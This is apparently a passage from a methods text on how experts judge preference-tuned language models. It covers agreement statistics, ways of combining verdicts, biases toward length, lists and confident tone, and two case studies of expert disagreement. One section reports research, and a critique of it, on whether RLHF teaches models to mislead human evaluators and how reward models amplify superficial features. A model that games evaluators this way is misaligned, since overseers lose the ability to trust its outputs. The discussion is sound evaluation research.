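The high figures don't simply correct the low ones. PABAK is raw agreement on a different scale, so it adds no information, and AC1 depends on an assumption about guessing that the data can't confirm. The low kappa reflects a real limitation, which is that Ana and Ben never agreed on a pair in which the baseline was better. Their verdicts would be useless to a developer looking for the prompts that preference tuning had made worse. They are consistent on the win rate, however, which was 96% for both evaluators.

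Low agreement doesn't invalidate an average. The general readers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues had a kappa of only 0.08 on the quality of excerpts from prompted models. With a win rate near 57%, this implies that two readers agreed on about 55% of pairs. The average preference was still clear because there were 516 readers. With three such readers, the average would have been mostly noise. The safest practice is to publish the full table of verdicts with raw agreement and one chance-corrected statistic chosen in advance.

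### Combining the verdicts

The simplest method is to pool all the verdicts and calculate one win rate. This works well when every evaluator judges the same number of pairs. But if one fast evaluator gives 300 of 400 verdicts and three others share the remaining 100, the result mainly reflects one person's standard. As a sample of evaluators, this panel is equivalent to only about 1.7 people who contribute equally.

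A majority vote turns the verdicts on each prompt into one. If three evaluators are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

$$0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3=0.784$$

The first term is the probability that all three evaluators are right, and the second is the probability that exactly two are. A majority vote of five such evaluators would be right 83.7% of the time.

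The gain depends on evaluators making their mistakes independently. Suppose each evaluator is still right 70% of the time, but in 20% of pairs all of them believe the same confident falsehood. The majority of three is then right about 77% of the time, and adding more evaluators cannot raise this above 80%. If they make all their mistakes on the same pairs, three are no more accurate than one. A majority can even be less accurate than an individual. On technical questions where non-experts are right only 40% of the time, a majority of three non-experts with independent errors is right 35% of the time.

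When there is no right answer, a majority vote exaggerates the evaluators' preferences. Suppose that on every prompt, 60% of experts prefer the tuned model's answer. Pooling individual votes gives a win rate of about 60%, but majority voting gives about 65% with panels of three and 98% with panels of 101. Majority win rates from panels of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

This effect may explain a difference between two studies of literary writing. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) also compares MFA-trained writers with prompted models, and reports that, by majority vote, experts preferred the human excerpt for quality in 82.7% of comparisons and lay judges in 44.0%. The odds ratio from Chakrabarty and colleagues implies that individual MFA readers chose the human excerpt about 73% of the time. A majority of three independent readers with that preference would choose it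 about 82% of the time, so the experts in both studies could have had equally strong preferences.

A third method is to calculate each evaluator's win rate and average them. Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev have win rates of 52%, 58%, 64% and 70%, each from 100 pairs. The average is 61% and the standard deviation is 7.7 points. Dividing by $\sqrt4$ gives a standard error of 3.9 points. With only four evaluators, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18 rather than 1.96, so the interval runs from about 49% to 73%. Eight evaluators with the same average and standard deviation would give an interval of about 55% to 67%. These intervals account for differences between evaluators if the panel is a fair sample of the group.

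The four win rates also give an estimate of how much evaluators really differ. Their standard deviation is 7.7 points, but chance alone would produce about 4.9 points with 100 verdicts each. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of $\sqrt{7.7^2-4.9^2}\approx6$ points. An estimate from four people is very rough, but it would help the team decide how many evaluators to hire next time.

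A mixed model does this more formally, but three or four people are too few for it to estimate how much evaluators vary. Chakrabarty and colleagues used a simpler related method, logistic regression with standard errors that allow for correlation among each reader's verdicts. This was reasonable with 28 readers in the smaller group.

For most win-rate studies, the best headline figure is the average of the evaluators' win rates, reported with each evaluator's own rate. A mixed model becomes worthwhile with ten or more evaluators. Majority voting suits questions that have a right answer, such as which of two diagnoses fits the test results.

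### Disagreement as information

Some researchers object to reducing people's judgments to a single number, as all these methods do. Pandita, Welty and colleagues describe a movement called perspectivism, whose supporters argue that differences between people's labels often reflect real differences in viewpoint, especially on sensitive subjects such as hate speech. Averaging treats those differences as noise. Korn and Welty likewise argue that understanding why people disagree is as important as knowing where they agree.

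*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) provides evidence that readers differ systematically. It models each reader's opinion of a story as a weighted sum of the story's features, and finds two main types of reader. One type, mostly lay readers, gives the most weight to accessible text and rich language. Such a reader and a literary expert may both judge carefully and still choose different winners, and training them to agree would only hide the difference.

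The reply is that a company has to either release the new model or keep the old one. Riley and colleagues argue that a launch decision has no reliable basis without stable rankings, and a list of viewpoints doesn't rank the models. Someone must decide how much weight each group gets, and that choice can determine the winner. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the prompted models' win rate on quality was 27% among MFA readers and 57% among general readers. With equal weights, the AI excerpts are behind, at 42%. If general readers get 80% of the weight, perhaps because they buy most of the books, the AI excerpts are narrowly ahead, at 51%.

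No statistical method can choose these weights, because they depend on whom the product is for. But the team can choose them before it sees the verdicts, and it needn't combine the verdicts by averaging. For the medical assistant, the team might decide to release the tuned model if patients prefer it in at least 55% of comparisons and pharmacists find no more dangerous answers from it than from the baseline. Under this rule, a high win rate among patients can't make up for an increase in dangerous answers.

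Researchers also have to distinguish disagreement about values from error. If Ana preferred an answer because she missed a drug interaction that Ben noticed, she will probably change her mind when he points it out. If she noticed it too but thought the other answer was too frightening to be useful, they will still disagree. A short discussion of the disputed pairs, after everyone has recorded a verdict, can show whether errors or differences in values are more common. The win rate should still come from the original verdicts, because a confident colleague can talk someone out of a sound judgment.

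A team that settles on one rule can still publish every verdict with an anonymous evaluator ID, so that readers who would weight the groups differently can recalculate the result. Public benchmarks often omit these IDs, so Pandita, Welty and colleagues found few datasets suitable for their study.

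## What sways an evaluator's choice

Readers who have every verdict can reweight the groups, but reweighting won't remove a bias that all the evaluators share. If everyone on a panel tends to pick the longer of two answers, and the tuned model writes longer answers than the supervised baseline, the tuned model will win more often than its content deserves. An answer's layout or tone, the way the team runs the study, and the evaluators' own training and interests may also affect their choices.

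### Length

A long answer looks thorough at a glance, whereas checking its claims takes work. Length can sway experts too. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to answer 30 tasks from commercial legal practice, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favor, at three levels of quality ("excellent", "good" and "intermediate"). Practicing attorneys compared the answers in pairs and preferred the one prompted for higher quality in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons. But that answer was also the longer one 99.3% of the time, so the attorneys might have been responding to length.

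Yang and colleagues had 12 of the attorneys judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent answer in each pair stayed the same, but the model rewrote the weaker one. The old version had been shorter than the excellent answer, and the new version was longer by about the same number of words.

| Comparison | Judgments | Excellent answer wins when longer | Excellent answer wins when shorter |
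|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent vs. intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent vs. good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The overall fall was 26.7 points, with a 95% interval of 11 to 41 points. When the weaker answer was longer, the attorneys preferred it in 56% of comparisons. Some of the fall may have causes other than length, because rewriting an answer can change more than how long it is and the attorneys had already seen the excellent answer once.

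In a comparison with a supervised baseline, an evaluator's preference for longer answers helps whichever model writes more, which is often the tuned one. A team can check for this preference by reporting the tuned model's win rate separately for pairs in which its answer is longer and pairs in which it is shorter.

### When the longer answer deserves to win

An answer to a patient on warfarin gets longer when it includes a warning about bleeding, and a pharmacist who prefers the longer answer because of the warning isn't biased. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that crowd workers gave longer answers higher scores only up to the point where the answers began to repeat themselves. This suggests that readers value the information added by longer answers, not just their length.

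Evaluators can also prefer a longer answer when it is no better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that in pairwise comparisons of clinical answers, the preferred answers were systematically longer but tended to score lower on safety-critical criteria.

A length-adjusted win rate is an attempt to estimate how often a model would win if neither side had the advantage of length. Yang and colleagues used a simple version. They assumed that being longer adds a fixed amount $L$ to the better answer's win rate and that being shorter subtracts the same amount:

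$$p_{\text{longer}}=50\%+Q+L,\qquad p_{\text{shorter}}=50\%+Q-L$$

Here $Q$ is the lead that remains after removing the effect of length. $L$ is half the difference between 70.3% and 43.7%, or 13.3 points. The average of the two rates is 57.0%, so $Q$ is 7 points, about a third of the original lead. The interval for $Q$ runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points, so the better answers may have had almost no advantage apart from their length.

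The same arithmetic applies to an ordinary study. Suppose the tuned model's answer is longer in 320 of 400 pairs and wins 70% of them. In the other 80 pairs its answer is shorter, and it wins 45%. The raw win rate is 65%, and the adjusted rate is the simple average of 70% and 45%, or 57.5%.

This adjustment assumes that the two sets of pairs are alike apart from length. They may differ in other ways, for instance if the tuned model writes shorter answers mainly to simple factual questions, where it has little room to improve. The team also needs enough pairs of both kinds. In the original legal data, the better answer was shorter in only about 11 of the 1,530 comparisons, which is too few for this adjustment.

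A regression can use the size of the gap as well as its direction, usually by assuming that the log-odds of winning rise steadily with the difference in word count. The attorneys didn't follow that pattern. They preferred the better answer 64% of the time in the quarter of comparisons with the smallest gaps and 66% in the quarter with the largest, yet reversing the direction of the gap changed the result by 27 points. Such a regression could have led an analyst to think length hardly mattered.

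The hardest assumption to defend is that length and quality are separable. If preference tuning taught the model to add warnings that the baseline left out, an adjustment for length removes part of a real improvement. It is therefore best to publish both the raw and the adjusted win rates. For a sample of pairs, the team can also ask an expert to strike out every sentence in the longer answer that the user doesn't need. If the expert strikes out most of the extra text, the raw win rate is probably too high.

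### Lists and headings

Lists and headings make an answer easier to skim, and may make it look better organized than it is. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset that developers use to train reward models. Annotators had chosen the answer with a list or similar structure 65.5% of the time when only one answer in the pair had it, and the answer with technical jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it.

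Those answers also differed in other ways, so Bharadwaj and colleagues created pairs that differed mainly in one feature. For example, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions from Chatbot Arena to make them more structured. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote determined the preferred answer. People again favored the structured versions, about as often as reward models did.

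An evaluator's preference for formatted answers pushes the result toward the model that formats more heavily. A team can estimate this effect by showing a random half of the pairs as plain text. If the tuned model wins 65% of the formatted pairs and 56% of the plain ones, formatting probably accounts for about 9 percentage points, although measuring such a difference well takes several hundred pairs in each half. Removing formatting from every pair would make the test less realistic, since users may find a list more useful than a paragraph.

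### A confident tone

People tend to take confidence as a sign of knowledge, and an evaluator who can't easily check a claim may rely on how firmly it is stated. Hosking and colleagues tested this with five language models from 2023, which wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. In a hidden instruction, the researchers asked the models to be cautious or assertive, or didn't mention tone. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, then marked factual errors in the answers. The researchers also checked a sample of the answers themselves.

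| Tone requested | Answers in which crowd workers found a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers had the most errors by Hosking and colleagues' count and the fewest by the crowd workers' count. The cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were testing for and acknowledge that their counts are not strictly unbiased, but a tenfold gap is too large for a few borderline cases to explain.

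Overall quality scores also rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68. It is unclear which caused which, since good answers may sound more assured. In a separate analysis, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. A win rate based on overall preference can therefore hide an increase in errors.

A confident tone should sway experts less on questions within their specialty, because an expert who knows the right dose doesn't need tone as a clue. It may sway them more when, for example, a cardiologist judges an answer about skin disease. This favors the tuned model if preference tuning has made it more assertive than the baseline. The best control is a separate fact check by someone who has a reference source and doesn't know which answer won. The team can then report how often the tuned model won with an answer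 that contained an error.

### Agreement with the evaluator

An answer that confirms what a reader already believes seems more convincing and takes less effort to accept. The evidence that human evaluators reward such answers is weaker than the evidence on length or tone. Bharadwaj and colleagues generated 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. Each question had two answers, one neutral and one that agreed excessively with the user. People chose the excessively agreeable answer only about half the time, whereas language models acting as judges chose it 75 to 85% of the time.

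But these evaluators were reading answers that flattered someone else. When an economist who opposes rent control compares two answers about it, one of them may agree with the economist. If the people who supplied the preference data also opposed rent control, the tuned model will probably have learned to express that view, and the economist's verdicts will favor the tuned model. A team can mark the contested prompts in advance and assign them to experts on both sides. If it has only one expert, it can ask for the expert's position on each contested question before showing the answers, then compare the win rate on those prompts with the rate on the others.

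### Why preference tuning can amplify these features

Suppose annotators slightly prefer answers with lists. A reward model trained on their choices learns which features predict the winner, and lists are much easier to detect than subtle factual errors. The reward model may therefore give lists more weight than the annotators did. During RLHF, the language model can then easily raise its score by adding lists. DPO can produce the same bias, since it uses the same choices.

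The result can be a sizable win rate with no improvement in content. Suppose the tuned model uses lists in 90% of its answers and the baseline in 30%. If these choices are independent, only the tuned model's answer has a list in 63% of pairs, and only the baseline's has one in 3%. If evaluators choose the answer with the list 65.5% of the time and otherwise have no preference, the tuned model wins

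$$0.63\times0.655+0.03\times0.345+0.34\times0.5\approx59\%$$

of comparisons. A study with a few hundred judgments would probably find this lead significant. Hiring new evaluators, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, offers no protection if the new ones like lists as much as the old ones.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found evidence of the amplifying step. Across five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the average correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 when people judged and +0.36 when a reward model did. But amplification does not always help the tuned model. The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon and vagueness. A language model that learned from those reward models might become vaguer and use more jargon, and so lose comparisons.

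The evidence that tuning itself makes models more assertive is preliminary. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of perceived quality. But the two models differed in many other ways, and Command had also been trained on preference scores, so this was not a comparison of a tuned model with its supervised baseline.

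*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) made a stronger claim, that RLHF can raise the error rate of people judging a model's answers. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) later found serious faults in the training setup. One task required the model to answer questions about a story, but the code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model did not receive the story, so it could reward only how plausible an argument sounded.

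Chandna and colleagues reran one version of this task with the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas the original study had found no improvement. They didn't repeat the human experiment or rerun the other versions, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. It is still unknown how often ordinary preference tuning produces this effect.

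### Order on the page

An evaluator may favor the first answer because it sets expectations, or the second because it is fresher in memory. Recent human evidence suggests the average effect of order is small. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which used pairs in random order, people chose the second answer almost exactly 50% of the time. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) favored the second answer by about 5 points, but stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

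Even if evaluators choose the left-hand answer 50% of the time on average, some may favor the left and others the right, and these biases would not cancel out in a study with only one evaluator. Repeating pairs with the answers swapped is a better test of side bias. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual study, did this with 10% of its pairs, and evaluators' verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. A habit of choosing one side could therefore have decided no more than about one pair in ten.

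Randomizing the order of the answers is the best control, and it also makes it easy to check afterwards whether a single evaluator favors one side. In 400 decisive judgments with random order, an evaluator with no such habit should choose the left-hand answer about 45% to 55% of the time.

### Fatigue and drifting standards

Judging expert work is slow. In *JudgmentBench*, the median time for most of the legal tasks was over ten minutes. At 12 minutes each, 100 tasks would take one attorney 20 hours. On several tasks, attorneys skipped 15% or more of the evaluations. If people skip the longest or most difficult material, the win rate reflects only the easier part of the prompt set, so a team should report the number of skipped pairs.

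Fatigue can push the win rate in either direction. Suppose an evaluator prefers the tuned model in 55% of pairs when reading carefully, but late in the day stops reading carefully in 40% of pairs. If they guess at random in those pairs, the win rate falls to 53%. If they pick the longer answer, and the tuned model's answer is longer 80% of the time, the win rate rises to 65%. The second possibility is more worrying because it inflates the tuned model's lead.

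An expert's standards can also change without fatigue. An expert who discovers an invented reference in the thirtieth pair may start checking every reference, and such a change in what the expert looks for can alter which answer wins. Becoming generally stricter, as the Chatbot Arena voters did, affects both answers in a pair and mostly changes the number of "both are bad" verdicts.

Short sessions help keep an evaluator's standards consistent, and a random order of prompts helps by keeping one type of question from falling entirely at the end. When a study compares two tuned versions with the same baseline, the team should mix the two sets of pairs, because otherwise a change in the evaluator's standards could look like a difference between the versions. Comparing the first half of the judgments with the second will reveal only a large drift. With 200 judgments in each half, the difference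 between the two win rates has a margin of error of about 10 points.

### The wording of the question

Giving evaluators a list of criteria directs their attention to the items on it. Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowd workers to check answers for specific errors before giving an overall score, and another group to give only the overall score. The first group's scores depended more closely on almost every kind of error on the list. A checklist that asks about factual errors will therefore probably reduce an overconfident model's advantage.

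Evaluators asked to rate several criteria may not judge each one separately. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that the model had written for a different prompt. Crowd workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. Their poor overall impression had apparently affected their ratings on the other criteria. A good impression of the tuned model's style could likewise raise its score for accuracy.

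Detailed scoring can also give a different win rate from direct comparison. In *JudgmentBench*, attorneys scored some answers against criteria that legal experts had written for each task. The better answer scored higher 54.2% of the time, compared with a 66.9% win rate when attorneys chose between two answers directly. Direct comparison took less than half the time, and Yang and colleagues conclude that it detects quality better. But its win rate falls to 57.0% after adjusting for length, so some of its advantage may come from sensitivity to length.

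A team that wants to know what users would choose should ask evaluators for an overall verdict before asking about details. Publishing the exact wording of the questions lets readers see whether the criteria resemble those used to collect the training preferences.

### Recognizing the model

Recognizing a model biases an evaluator's verdict only if they expect something of that model. An expert may notice that answers ending with an offer of further help are usually better, and start choosing them without reading closely. Yang and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own study, in which stylistic traces of the prompts might have revealed an answer's intended quality. The bias usually favors the preference-tuned model, because evaluators tend to assume the newer model is better. If an evaluator recognizes that model in 30% of pairs and always chooses it there, its win rate will be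 65% even if the two models are equally good.

Decoy pairs can measure how much the tuned model's style contributes to its win rate. The team takes two baseline answers of similar quality, gives one the tuned model's headings and closing phrases, and mixes these pairs in with the rest. If style has no effect, the restyled answer should win about half the time. If it wins 60% of the time, the evaluator either likes the style or associates it with the better model, and either would inflate the tuned model's win rate.

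### Training, place and language

Experts in the same field can learn different standards. Suppose a user asks why they keep arguing with their partner. One answer suggests writing down the thoughts that come before each argument, while the other asks about the arguments the user saw as a child. A cognitive behavioral therapist will probably prefer the first and a psychodynamic therapist the second. If cognitive behavioral therapists supplied the preference data, an evaluator from that school will tend to favor the tuned model, and a psychodynamic evaluator may favor the baseline.

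Local practice also sways an evaluator's choice. American laboratories report blood glucose in milligrams per deciliter and British ones in millimoles per liter, so a doctor may mark down a correct answer for using the other country's units. Yang and colleagues warn that their results reflect the conventions of American law and may not hold under other legal systems.

The effect of length may depend on language. In *PRIMEAPE*, people favored longer answers most often in Hindi, choosing the longer one 85.6% of the time when judging relevance. Hindi readers may expect fuller answers, or the short Hindi answers may have been unusually poor. Either way, a length adjustment estimated from English verdicts may be wrong for Hindi.

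The direction of these effects depends on how closely the evaluator resembles the people who produced the training data. A team should therefore report the professional training, country and language of both groups. To claim that the model suits therapists in general, the team needs evaluators from more than one school of therapy.

### A stake in the result

Evaluators who helped write the study usually hope the new model wins, and that hope can sway their choices in close cases even if they don't cheat. If an impartial evaluator would split 20% of all pairs evenly between the two models, an evaluator who favors the tuned model in every one of those pairs raises its win rate by 10 points. Blinding may not prevent this, because the people who built a model are especially likely to recognize its answers.

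Having helped create the training data can also sway an evaluator. An expert whose preferences trained the tuned model may especially like its answers. An expert who wrote the example answers contributed to both models, and may even favor the baseline if its phrasing stays closer to their own.

Results from the held-out labelers in the InstructGPT study suggest that this effect was small among contractors. But contractors have little reason to care which model wins, so the results are weaker evidence about authors. The obvious remedy is to use an outside evaluator. If that isn't possible, the paper should state the author's role beside the win rate, not just in the acknowledgements.

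### What averaging removes

One way to see which of these biases a larger panel would reduce is to split evaluator $e$'s long-run win rate into parts:

$$W_e=q+B+b_e$$

Here $q$ is what the win rate would be from content alone, $B$ is the shift that all evaluators share, and $b_e$ is how far evaluator $e$ differs from the group. Averaging over more evaluators shrinks the contribution of $b_e$ but leaves $B$ unchanged.

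Personal taste belongs in $b_e$. It can be quite stable, as *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found for four annotators who differed in which labels they used and how they tended to explain them. Averaging also reduces random inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate group of bad annotators, so dismissing a few people would not have removed it. Drift averages out too if evaluators change in different ways and at different times, but not if they all start relying on length when they get tired.

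The effects of length, formatting and confidence belong mostly in $B$, at least to the extent that people share them. The effect of a school of thought also belongs there if every evaluator follows it, as does the effect of a stake in the result if they all work for the developer. Suppose two models are equally good, but a shared liking for length adds 8 points to the tuned model's win rate, raising it to 58% on average, and evaluators vary around that average with a standard deviation of 10 points. Even with unlimited prompts, one evaluator could easily report anything from 40% to 75%. Twenty evaluators would give an average near 58% with an interval of about 53% to 63%, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the tuned model's content is better.

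A team can detect a shared bias by changing the answers, as Yang and colleagues did with length. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can help a team decide which features to change. It searches preference data for features that predict which answer people choose, so the researcher doesn't have to name them in advance. Across seven datasets, a small number of understandable features explained much of what annotators preferred. If one of those features is also much more common in the tuned model's answers than in the baseline's, a team can rewrite a sample of pairs to remove it and check whether the tuned model still leads.

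## Two studies in which the choice of expert mattered

A pooled win rate hides how far each evaluator differs from the group. Two studies from September 2026 also report results by expert, so a reader can work out what each study would have found with just one expert. One compares treatment plans for infertility, and the other compares answers to ethical and religious questions.

### A supervised model and a more accurate successor

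In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter medical model on patient records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. Given a patient's age, hormone levels, scan reports and medical history, the model writes out its reasoning and recommends a treatment, a drug regimen for stimulating the ovaries, and a starting dose.

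They then trained this supervised model further with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model wrote five answers to each case, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The score depended on how well four items matched the hospital record, not on the written reasoning. The treatment and the stimulation regimen counted for 30% each, and the type of infertility and the starting dose for 20% each.

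GRPO therefore optimized the correctness of the final answer, not human preferences, so this was not preference tuning. Liu and colleagues also trained a DPO version, but the specialists never judged it. The specialists still made the usual comparison between a supervised baseline and a further-trained version of it.

Automatic scores on 821 held-out cases slightly favored the GRPO model:

| Measure | Supervised | GRPO |
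|---|---|---|
| Type of infertility correct | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Treatment correct | 73.8% | 76.5% |
| Stimulation regimen correct | 63.7% | 62.4% |
| Average of these three | 76.7% | 77.1% |
| Initial diagnosis matches in full | 16.1% | 20.3% |
| Average error in starting dose | 43.9 units | 44.9 units |

Liu and colleagues describe GRPO as consistently the most accurate method, but it was less accurate than the supervised model on the regimen and the dose. Its lead on treatment was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .118). The GRPO model was probably more accurate overall, but certainly not by much.

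### What the two specialists preferred

Two specialists in reproductive medicine, who both co-wrote the paper, reviewed 100 cases. For each case they saw three unlabeled answers in random order and picked the best. Two answers came from the models, and the third was the plan that the patient's own doctor had recorded, with reasoning that ChatGPT-4o had drafted and specialists had edited. They picked the supervised model's answer in 51.2% of the 200 choices, the GRPO model's in 26.2% and the doctor's plan in 22.6%.

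To calculate a head-to-head win rate, Liu and colleagues left out the choices that went to the doctor's plan, since those don't show which model the specialist preferred. About 155 of the 200 choices remained, and the supervised model won 66.2% of them (adjusted p < .001). If the other 45 had split evenly between the models, its win rate would have been about 62%.

One of the two specialists preferred the supervised model in 77.5% of head-to-head comparisons, and the other in 54%. The article doesn't identify which author was which, so they are Specialist A and Specialist B here.

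If each specialist made about half of the 155 choices, the 95% interval around Specialist A's 77.5% runs from about 67% to 85%. From Specialist A's choices alone, a reader would have concluded that GRPO had made the model's answers much less convincing to experts.

With only Specialist B, the interval would have run from about 43% to 65%, and a binomial test against 50% would have given a p-value of about .5. That result is compatible with no difference between the models, or even a modest preference for GRPO. But it doesn't show that the models were equally good, because a test on 77 choices has 80% power only if the true win rate is about 66% or higher.

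The 23.5-point gap between the specialists is too large to blame on chance. If both had the same long-run win rate, a gap that large would arise less than 1% of the time. After subtracting the chance variation, the estimated standard deviation between evaluators is about 16 points, well above the 10 points in the earlier examples, but an estimate from two people could be very far off. The study also can't give a useful interval for specialists in general. With only two evaluators, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.7 instead of 1.96, and the interval covers every win rate from 0 to 100%.

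### An interval for 200 judgments on 100 cases

The published interval for the supervised model's 51.2% share of the three-way choice is 44.2% to 58.1%. The textbook formula gives exactly this interval for 200 independent judgments, but the two specialists judged the same 100 cases. If they had always made the same choice, there would have been only 100 independent observations, and the interval would have been about 41% to 61%. The correct width is between those of these two intervals, depending on how often the specialists chose alike.

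This correction is small compared with the disagreement between the specialists. Even if the 155 head-to-head choices carried only as much information as 77, a 66.2% win rate would still be significantly above 50%. There is therefore good evidence that these two specialists, taken together, preferred the supervised model on cases like these, but a different pair might have had a very different average.

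The published agreement figures come from a separate task, so they don't show how often the specialists picked the same winner. In that task, each specialist rated both models' answers from 1 to 5 for diagnostic accuracy, reasoning and feasibility of treatment. The two specialists gave the same score 41% of the time and scores within one point of each other 93.7% of the time. Weighted kappa, which penalizes larger gaps more heavily, was 0.05, PABAK was 0.26 and AC1 was 0.32.

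Liu and colleagues consider kappa uninformative because the ratings were concentrated on a few scores, and they rely on the other figures, which they call fair to moderate. But judging by the raw ratings, the low kappa seems closer to the truth. About 62% of the ratings were 4, 24% were 5 and 14% were 3. Two people who drew scores at random in those proportions would match about 46% of the time and land within one point of each other about 93% of the time. The specialists did no better on either measure. (Chance agreement would be somewhat lower if one specialist was generally stricter than the other.) PABAK is higher because it sets chance agreement at 20%, as if all five scores were equally common, although the specialists almost never gave a 1 or a 2. AC1 sets chance agreement even lower, at about 13%.

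The average ratings favored the supervised model by 0.09 points for reasoning and 0.12 points for feasibility. Liu and colleagues argue that their conclusion doesn't depend on a single measurement, because the ratings, the choices and one of the automatic results all point the same way. But the same two people gave the ratings and made the choices, so the match between them doesn't show whether other specialists would agree. The automatic result, that GRPO did worse on treatments in which a single sperm is injected into the egg, concerns accuracy in one group of patients rather than what experts prefer.

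The results section of the earlier preprint, *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025), gave only pooled win rates, so it didn't show Specialist B's near-even split. The abstract said that clinicians "consistently prefer" the supervised model. The preprint also reported the differences in reasoning and feasibility as significant, with adjusted p-values of .048 and .045. In the journal version, these rose to .07 and .06, probably because of a stricter correction for testing three criteria, and the abstract calls the clinical findings exploratory. The specialists' average ratings were the same in both versions.

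Both specialists were also authors, so they had a stake in the result. A preference for the baseline is less suspicious than a preference for the newer model would have been, but the paper's main claim, that doctors trusted the more accurate model less, depends on the authors' own verdicts.

### Three scholars and a set of curated preferences

In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to answer questions in line with a framework based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. Over about a year, seven scholars in three teams produced around 2,800 example answers and 5,400 preference pairs, in Arabic and English. The scholars made most of the pairs by marking existing models' answers as unacceptable and matching each with an approved answer.

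The researchers, most of them in Qatar, then trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter model:

| Model | Supervised stage | DPO stage |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | general examples | general pairs |
| SFT-Only | general and curated examples | general pairs |
| SFT+DPO | general and curated examples | general and curated pairs |

Despite its name, SFT-Only went through a DPO stage with about 190,000 general preference pairs, so it is not a supervised baseline. Comparing it with SFT+DPO measures the effect of adding the curated pairs to the general ones, not the effect of preference tuning as a whole. The curated pairs are less than 3% of the total, so a small difference would not be surprising.

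The three senior scholars who led the teams judged the answers blind. Each wrote 50 new prompts, and all three judged all 150, choosing a winner, a tie or "both fail". Here are their verdicts on SFT-Only and SFT+DPO, with the number of prompts worked out from the published percentages:

| | SFT+DPO wins | SFT-Only wins | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 15 (10.0%) | 16 (10.7%) | 75 (50.0%) | 44 (29.3%) |
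| Expert 2 | 56 (37.3%) | 36 (24.0%) | 57 (38.0%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Expert 3 | 55 (36.7%) | 42 (28.0%) | 32 (21.3%) | 21 (14.0%) |
| All | 126 (28.0%) | 94 (20.9%) | 164 (36.4%) | 66 (14.7%) |

A reader who saw only Expert 1's verdicts would have concluded that the curated pairs made no difference and that both models often failed. A reader who saw only Expert 2's would have found a significant improvement and almost no prompts where both models failed. Expert 3's verdicts favored SFT+DPO, but not significantly.

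Sencar and colleagues allowed for clustering by testing the pooled result on each prompt's majority vote, which gave a p-value of .166. The test was one-sided, looking only for an improvement, and a two-sided test would roughly double the p-value. Majority voting also discarded about a quarter of the prompts, because the three experts gave three different verdicts on them. A two-sided test that treats all 220 decisive judgments as independent gives a p-value of about .04, but it exaggerates the evidence to the extent that experts tended to agree on the same prompt. The evidence for an improvement is therefore weak, though stronger than .166 suggests.

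Fleiss' kappa for the experts' verdicts was 0.036, which implies that two experts agreed on about 30% of the prompts, compared with 28% by chance. Sencar and colleagues say that all three experts nevertheless favored the same model in every comparison. But in this comparison, Expert 1 favored SFT-Only by 16 to 15, which is better described as no preference.

### Did the experts really disagree about the models?

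With ties and failures in the denominator, SFT+DPO's win rate was 10.0% for Expert 1 and 37.3% for Expert 2. This looks like a serious disagreement about the model, but Expert 1 named a winner on only 31 prompts, while Expert 2 did so on 92. Using only the decisive judgments brings the experts much closer together:

| | Decisive judgments | SFT+DPO's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 31 | 48% | 32% to 65% |
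| Expert 2 | 92 | 61% | 51% to 70% |
| Expert 3 | 97 | 57% | 47% to 66% |

If all three experts had the same long-run win rate of 57%, chance would produce a spread at least this wide almost half the time. The observed variation is no larger than we would expect from chance alone. The experts may still have had different preferences, since a true difference of several points could easily go undetected with only three people, one of whom gave just 31 verdicts. But the contrast between one expert's significant result and another's even split is not evidence that they disagreed about which model was better. Expert 2's result was also only just significant. If none of the three experts had a preference, the chance that at least one result would reach the 5% level is about 14%.

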